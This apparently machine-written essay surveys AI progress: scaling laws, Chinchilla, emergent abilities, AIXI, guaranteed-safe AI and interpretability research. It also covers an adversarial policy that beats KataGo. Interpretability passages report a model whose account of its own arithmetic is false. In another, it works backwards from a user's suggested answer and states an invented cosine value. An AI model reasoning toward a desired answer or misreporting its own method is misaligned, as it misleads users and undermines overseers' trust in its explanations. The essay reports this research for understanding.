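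The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. The leading image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, which people had designed to apply the same small filters to every part of a picture, so that a cat produces much the same response in any corner. People also collected and labelled the training images, and chose a network's architecture to suit the problem. Brooks added that the growth in cheap computation was slowing, and that children don't need such enormous datasets, which suggested to him that something was missing.

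*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) tested part of this disagreement with a transformer, the more general kind of network used in language models. Transformers have much less knowledge of images built in than convolutional networks do. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Data had replaced some of the human design, as Sutton would expect. But the researchers still had to choose the new architecture, and other people had assembled the images.

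### The best case for theory first

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their experts try to build a machine that adds. Some enter facts one at a time, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", and say they need a bigger collection. Others propose training a neural network, having a program learn sums by reading, simulating evolution, or waiting for computers as powerful as the brain. Yudkowsky argued that all of them are trying to get around their ignorance of what addition is, when they need to find out.

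Understanding how addition works greatly reduces the number of cases someone needs to know. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and allowing one more digit in each number makes the table 100 times larger. Someone who understands carrying needs only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1, and these work for numbers of any length.

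Cyc looks a lot like the first group's project, but the parable is less convincing about neural networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock face with 113 hours, showing it 30 percent of the possible sums. At first it memorised them. With much more training, it used a general procedure to get nearly all the other sums right. Training can therefore find a rule its developers didn't supply, at least for a problem this small. But addition has a short rule, and nobody knows whether intelligence does. Sutton thought the contents of minds are far too complex for people to write down simply.

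A more lasting part of Yudkowsky's worry is that people who don't understand a machine can't tell where it will fail. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by AlphaZero's method. The opponent won over 97 percent of games, even though it played badly enough to lose to amateurs. It let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring of stones, and KataGo didn't respond in time. KataGo had played millions of games without anyone finding this weakness.

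The most complete formal theory of a general agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and treats each as a possible description of the world. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so shorter descriptions count for more. AIXI then follows the policy π, or plan for acting, with the highest weighted total of future reward:

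best policy = the π that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × reward(*q*, π)

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the longer one predicts 0 for left and 5 for right, the weighted totals are 8 for left and 5 for right, so AIXI goes left.

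No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce its next output. Hutter's computable version limits program length and running time, but the number of steps it needs to choose an action doubles with every extra bit of permitted length. At 1,000 bits, it would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps for each action. In 2011, Veness and colleagues built a far rougher approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man. So AIXI specifies precisely what an ideal agent would do, under strong assumptions, but is very little help to engineers trying to build one.

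AIXI also stands outside the world it reasons about, whereas a real machine is part of its world, can damage itself and is too small to model everything. Research on such problems is called *agent foundations*, and MIRI was for years the main organization doing it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), one of the field's best results, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The method is computable but far too slow to use. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to public communication and policy because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left to continue independently. Most agent foundations work aimed to make AGI safe rather than to build it.

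*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical approach, in which developers would write a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts in and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then check a proof that the system's actions meet the specification, or at least that the chance of violating it is below some limit. The system itself could remain opaque, since checking a proof doesn't require knowing how it was found. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a similar programme. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

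The proof is reliable only to the extent that the world model is accurate. A model of a power grid may be accurate enough to be useful, but nobody can yet write one that covers how people will respond to an AI system's advice. Existing tools can prove fairly simple properties of networks much smaller than the leading language models. No developer is known to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose system by October 2026. But AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which could make verification easier even if the modelling stays hard. Opaque systems would then be helping to supply the missing guarantees, which is roughly the opposite of the order that the theory-first claim requires.

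### The steam engine before thermodynamics

The steam engine preceded the theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then steam engines powered factories, ships and railways.

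Engineers had made steam engines many times more efficient largely by experiment. John Smeaton varied one part of a model engine at a time and roughly doubled the work that full-sized engines got from a given amount of coal. James Watt noticed that cooling the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam, so he added a separate condenser. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water their engines raised per bushel of coal, and engineers copied the best designs. They also drew on science. Newcomen's engine depended on the earlier discovery of atmospheric pressure, and Watt measured the heat that steam gives up as it condenses.

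Carnot's theory added a limit that experiments alone could not have established. In its later form, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is:

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150 °C (423 K) and releases heat at 40 °C (313 K) can therefore convert at most 26 percent of the heat into work, whatever its mechanism. Engineers learned from this limit that they should aim for higher temperatures, and that some of the machines inventors were still trying to build were impossible. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory to design a new engine, which became far more efficient than the steam engines of its day. But his original cycle proved impractical, and he needed years of experiments to find one that worked.

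For AI, this precedent supports the trial-and-error claim, since a useful machine and a long series of improvements came before the theory. It is less reassuring about safety, because steam boilers kept exploding for much of the nineteenth century. Explosions declined mainly because of better materials, inspection and enforced standards. Steam engineers could also open a failed engine and see what each part did, which developers of large neural networks mostly can't.

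## GPT-2 to GPT-4: predictable gains from an unexplained method

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI trained three language models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, using much the same method at increasing scale. Like the Cornish mine owners with their monthly engine figures, OpenAI's researchers worked from measurements instead of a theory. The scaling laws they fitted to these measurements predicted a larger model's average error well, but its abilities were much harder to predict.

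GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. Current systems do far better than all the scores below.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They measured each model's loss, *L*, on text kept out of training. This is the average error described earlier, in natural logarithms. The loss fell along a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

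L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

*N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. *D* is the number of training tokens. *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and data. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a 5 percent cut whether the model starts with a million weights or a billion. The large constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

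The network's shape hardly affected the loss. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The formulas also held beyond the models used to fit them. GPT-3's training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. For that amount, the third formula gives a loss of 1.76, and the trend OpenAI later reported with GPT-3 gives 1.73.

However, Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to advise developers on how to use more compute, and that advice was wrong. They recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built models with up to 530 billion weights and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

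### Chinchilla and the revised law

A team at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion weights and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. They gave two main reasons for the earlier mistake. Kaplan's team had planned every run around the same number of tokens, which made training on less data look worse than it needed to be, and many of its models were very small. The new formula was:

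L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large those two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and dataset grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

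DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, since each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token. That makes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, a little over a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits it evenly, both size and data grow by √10, or about 3.2 times, to 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens:

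L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by less than 4 percent, but most of the loss is the floor *E*, which no model can remove. The part above the floor falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or by 29 percent. Small differences per token also add up, so over 1,000 tokens the larger model would give the actual text a probability about 10³¹ times higher.

Chinchilla itself is evidence that small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. DeepMind had already trained a larger model, Gopher, with about the same compute but 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.05 or so higher than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied and often difficult tasks, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent.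 (DeepMind had also switched to a slightly better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the change in size and data may not explain all of the gain.)

The published constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs by reading the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, then fitted the formula again. They found two errors. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to make the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical dataset. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values. The corrected formula is:

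L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.97, and ten times the compute brings it down to 1.92. The correction supports the advice to scale size and data equally, because the faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. But the corrected floor is higher, and the loss that more scale could still remove from Chinchilla fell from 0.247 to 0.157. The formula is therefore more reliable for dividing compute between size and data than for predicting how much improvement remains.

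### Why the loss follows a power law

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says the reason for the power law is still unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for much simpler networks suggests an exponent of 0.5 for the size term, well above the 0.34 they measured.

Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose a plausible explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, predicting text takes many separate skills, and a network learns the most often useful ones first. If the usefulness of the *k*th skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after a network has learned *n* skills, the loss from those it hasn't learned is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. The smooth curve would then be the sum of many small jumps. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead try to derive the scaling laws from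 what happens as a network becomes infinitely large, and they describe theoretical understanding of the subject as very limited.

Developers still measure the exponents instead of deriving them from theory, and a trend can bend outside the measured range. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own data, which suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget may be smaller than their formula implies.

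### What GPT-3 could do without being built for it

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that it could also pick up a task from examples. A user typed in 10 to 100 solved cases, followed by a new one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot learning. The model's weights don't change during the process, so it keeps nothing once that text is gone. As models got larger, accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose faster with examples than without them.

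On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples and 71.2 percent with 64 examples. Given examples of sums, it got essentially every two-digit addition right, about 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 9 percent of five-digit ones. A smaller version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit additions right. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1 percent of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers, but it had not fully learned the rule for carrying either. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such experiments, language models' accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on how often the particular numbers appear in text.

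GPT-3 may have learned less from the examples than the name suggests. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that nobody could learn French from a hundred translated sentences. GPT-3 must already have been able to translate French, and the examples showed that the user wanted a translation. Experiments by another pseudonymous researcher, janus, support this. When GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation. When asked to sort five numbers, it succeeded 28 percent of the time with a plain description of the task, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with a prompt that looked like documentation for a Python program and contained no examples.

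So OpenAI was partly measuring how well the model recognised a task it could already do. This makes the result less mysterious but the model's ability harder to measure, because a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen cited GPT-3 as evidence that once developers have an architecture that scales well, they can simply train ever larger networks. He argued that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. His view is close to the fixed-method claim. He contrasted it with a weaker view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that AGI needs large networks but also several new algorithms that people have to find piece by piece.

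His argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text better. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character to correct its guesses. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words and then associations between words brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, each improvement is much smaller. Always picking the right pronoun for "Janelle", rather than guessing between "he" and "she", improves prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering whether someone in a story is dead improves it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

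People can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern estimated that the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. He attributed this gap to everything the models still got wrong, including logic, cause and effect, and other people's intentions. He argued that a model would have to learn to reason to close the gap. Memorising would not be enough, because a table of every sum on the internet would take up far more of the network than a procedure for adding. Since the loss had kept falling as forecast, he expected larger models to keep progressing towards reasoning.

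Gwern admitted that this had long seemed to him like a magic trick. He had worried that reaching human-level prediction might take more text than exists, or that networks might spend all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 persuaded him that the process works at an affordable scale. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he appears to have mixed units, giving GPT-2's loss as 3.3 in bits and GPT-3's as 1.73 in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since a smaller drop brought the same new abilities. But it also shows how loosely anyone could connect loss to abilities, and Gwern knew of nobody who could say what a further drop would bring.

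### Does lower loss bring reasoning?

nostalgebraist broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the floor.
3. A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss will fall fast enough, at scales people can afford, for models to become noticeably more intelligent along the way.

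He accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. The abilities that matter for AGI might all depend on a last small reduction in loss that would take 100 more orders of magnitude of compute to reach. An ideal predictor of text would have to be able to write a textbook on advanced geometry, but this doesn't tell us when a real predictor will be able to.

The only evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed more intelligent than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted even that. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that researchers had given extra training on each task. He had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. The larger ones went longer before contradicting themselves, but their contradictions were just as senseless. In a plot summary by GPT-3, Dumbledore died and later turned up in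 hospital. Nostalgebraist forecast that larger models would become more reliable and very useful, but that their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities and little would come of it.

Chinchilla's results give this objection some support. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 8 of the 119 tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench, but these included college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and judging logical arguments. The individual tests are small, so this could be chance, but the pattern is consistent with average loss improving without an improvement in reasoning.

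GPT-4's results were evidence against his forecast about abstract reasoning. In 2023 it scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It also solved 92 percent of a set of school math word problems, compared with 57 percent for GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training. Models have since proved new theorems, so the forecast was wrong.

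His doubt about the argument holds up better. In the comments under his post, he suggested that he reasons by producing many plausible thoughts and rejecting most of them, whereas a language model cannot take back what it has written. After gains from larger pretraining runs slowed, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning and correct their own mistakes. Much of the later progress in reasoning therefore came from a new method in addition to lower loss, which supports the trial-and-error claim more than the strong form of Gwern's hypothesis.

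Gwern's record is also mixed. In notes added in 2025 to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, he said his most important mistake was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He had also expected scale to make image models resistant to deliberately misleading pictures, which nobody had yet confirmed. But in 2020 he had suggested that developers might combine large pretrained models with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding, which is roughly what they did.

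### The dispute over emergent abilities

nostalgebraist had written that models almost never go suddenly from lacking an ability to having it. He later added that he had been unaware of early BIG-bench results, in which some tasks showed a sudden improvement at around 100 billion weights.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. This was worrying for safety because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

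Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct choice highest.

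To see how the first rule produces a jump, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance for each token | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols would have to change to correct each answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance even under the strict rule. They made familiar image-recognition networks seem to gain emergent abilities, too, by choosing a strict enough score.

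This convincingly explains many of the graphs, but it doesn't make the abilities easy to forecast. People often care about the harsh score, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. janus had made this point in reply to nostalgebraist. In a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time almost never finishes, while one that gets 99 percent right finishes more than a third of the time. To foresee that change, a developer would have to know in advance which steps the task needs and measure small models' success at each.

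Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models place on wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer and others. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong one 0.15, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.30 but the wrong one 0.35. The larger model predicts the correct text better but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast how the probability of every wrong option changes.

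Some jumps may also be real changes in mechanism, as when the network that learned clock arithmetic switched from memorising to a general procedure. If large models make many such changes at different sizes, the average loss could stay smooth, and a developer watching only the average would not be able to predict any of them.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

GPT-4 was too expensive to train several times with different settings, so OpenAI needed to know from small runs whether the large one would work. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

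L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *C* is compute, *c* is the floor, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants, with *b* negative so that the loss falls as compute grows. Shortly after the training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. The forecast was very accurate. The regularity was partly a result of engineering, since OpenAI had worked hard to develop training methods that behave the same way at very different sizes.

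OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extended the trend in the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method only works for problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. It therefore can't forecast abilities that smaller models lack entirely, which are the ones a developer would most like to know about in advance.

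Even a clear trend can reverse. One test described a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, and asked whether the person should have taken it. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones because they based their answers on the outcome, but GPT-4 got almost every case right.

People who forecast test scores directly didn't do well either. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022, more than a year early. The change that mattered most was a better division of the same compute between model size and training data, which the scaling law of the time had got wrong.

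A developer can use a scaling law to choose a model's size, decide how much text to collect and notice if a training run is going badly. To predict a particular ability, the developer also needs a test on which small models already show measurable progress. Some properties are barely related to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 samples each from Gopher and Chinchilla and used a program to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. The averages were nearly the same, 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla predicted text better.

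## Looking inside trained networks: how much is understood

Scaling laws and test scores describe how well a network performs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what calculation its weights carry out. They have done this almost completely for a few tiny networks, but only for small parts of large language models.

### A network that adds by rotating

The best-explained case is the network mentioned earlier that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with roughly 227,000 weights, while GPT-3 has nearly 800,000 times as many. The network received the 113 numbers as unrelated symbols, so no single input showed that they had an order or lay on a circle.

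Training nevertheless produced a network that adds by rotating. Suppose a clock hand points to 100, which is 318.6 degrees from the top. Turning it another 159.3 degrees, the angle for 50, brings it to 477.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

The network does this with sines and cosines. Its first layer turns each input number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many full turns the hand makes as *a* goes from 0 to 113. The middle layers then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

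cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last layer uses these results to give every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if *c* is the right answer. But at a frequency of 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, so a tiny inaccuracy could tip the choice. The trained network uses five frequencies at once and adds up the scores. A wrong answer can do well at some of them but not at all five:

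| Answer to 100 + 50 | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

(The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, which the table leaves out.)

People can easily find a convincing but false explanation for a network's numbers, so most of the work went into checking this one. Nanda's team first found that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves, and that the first layer's weights made substantial use of only six frequencies. Later layers relied on five of them. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's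 values, the error rose by 3 percent and the accuracy didn't change.

The researchers also deleted parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent. The part of the calculation they could explain was therefore more accurate than the whole network, presumably because it left out remnants of memorised answers. When they kept only the middle-layer activity that plays no part in the explanation, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

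The explanation also shows that the network's sudden improvement came from a gradual change in how it worked. For about the first 1,400 rounds of training, it memorised the sums it was shown. Over the next 8,000 rounds the rotating procedure gradually took over, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Training also pushed all the weights towards zero, and the rotating procedure needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, so the table then faded away. Accuracy on new sums jumped only at this last stage. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they knew which five frequencies the finished network used, and they could not forecast when the jump would come.

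Later studies have found the same kind of mechanism in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract description of how networks do modular addition, but notes earlier work where changing the training settings led to a different mechanism. So an explanation of one network may not fit another that gives the same answers.

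Knowing the mechanism can also help with design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a version of the network rebuilt to have less freedom to memorise, with the aim of making it learn the rotation straight away.

### Tracing steps in a large model

A language model is much harder to study this way, partly because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this is because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got around the problem by building an imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024.

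The imitation replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas, and the researchers label each one by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, a program traces which features influenced which others and removes the weak links. People then group related features by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper, calls the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

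Since the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing activity inside that model. For example, they gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model had used an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

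In the best-known example, a model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when someone asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

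The model explains addition the way people do because it learned the explanation from their texts. It learned to add through separate corrections to its weights, and nothing in training required its explanation to match the method it uses.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model therefore used the same mechanism for several tasks, which tests on sums alone would not have revealed.

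A model's written reasoning can also be misleading when it looks like a calculation. In one test, a user gave the model a problem that included a cosine it couldn't compute, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph indicates that it got this number by working backwards from the user's 4. Lindsey's team chose examples where their method worked, so these cases show that a model's account of itself can be false, but not how often.

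The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model did. One large gap is attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words it draws on. The method's imitation of the model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. When the method works, an experienced researcher needs an hour or two to get a clear picture of how the model handles one prompt, not counting follow-up tests.

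This matters most for safety, because failing to find a flaw in a model is weak evidence that it has none. Lindsey and colleagues make this point themselves. For example, if one model in five has a dangerous flaw, and an inspection finds a quarter of such flaws and never raises a false alarm (these numbers are invented), a clean inspection lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to only about 16 percent.

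### Reading words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic described a cheaper way to read part of a model's activity. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word it processes. Every layer updates the list, and the model computes its next word from the final version. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer affects the final lists, both at that word and at later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts, and the result is a grid of numbers, *J*. Apart from a rescaling step, they read a middle-layer list *h* with this formula:

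word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

*U* is the model's own fixed step that converts a final list to a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* would tend to make the model write at some point, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a grid. They call the patterns it picks out the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers edited these patterns in Claude. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital,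 language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so the separate calculations must have been using one shared representation.

The researchers also removed the most active J-space patterns. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the human brain. Anthropic emphasises that nobody designed this structure, and that the experiments can't settle whether Claude has experiences.

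The swaps are good evidence that the model partly relies on the J-space. But the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the lens only picks out concepts that correspond to a single token. Nobody knows what determines which concepts enter it. In comments that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache connect this to the addition example (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They suggest that a model, like a person, may be able to report only some of its processing and make up an account of the rest, though they say the evidence is still thin.

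Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the central experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models have some such working memory, but not every detail of the paper's account. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour, but also to produce many false positives, and he doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important.

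### Fragments without a theory

In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that results like these don't amount to a theory. No mathematical framework yet explains how large networks form concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which kinds of reasoning will appear at a given scale. Park writes that mathematicians ask of any unfamiliar object what its symmetries are and what stays the same when it changes, and that nobody can answer such questions about the inside of a leading AI model. Park wrote the essay to call for American mathematics funding and so has a reason to stress the gap, but researchers trying to derive scaling laws describe their own field similarly.

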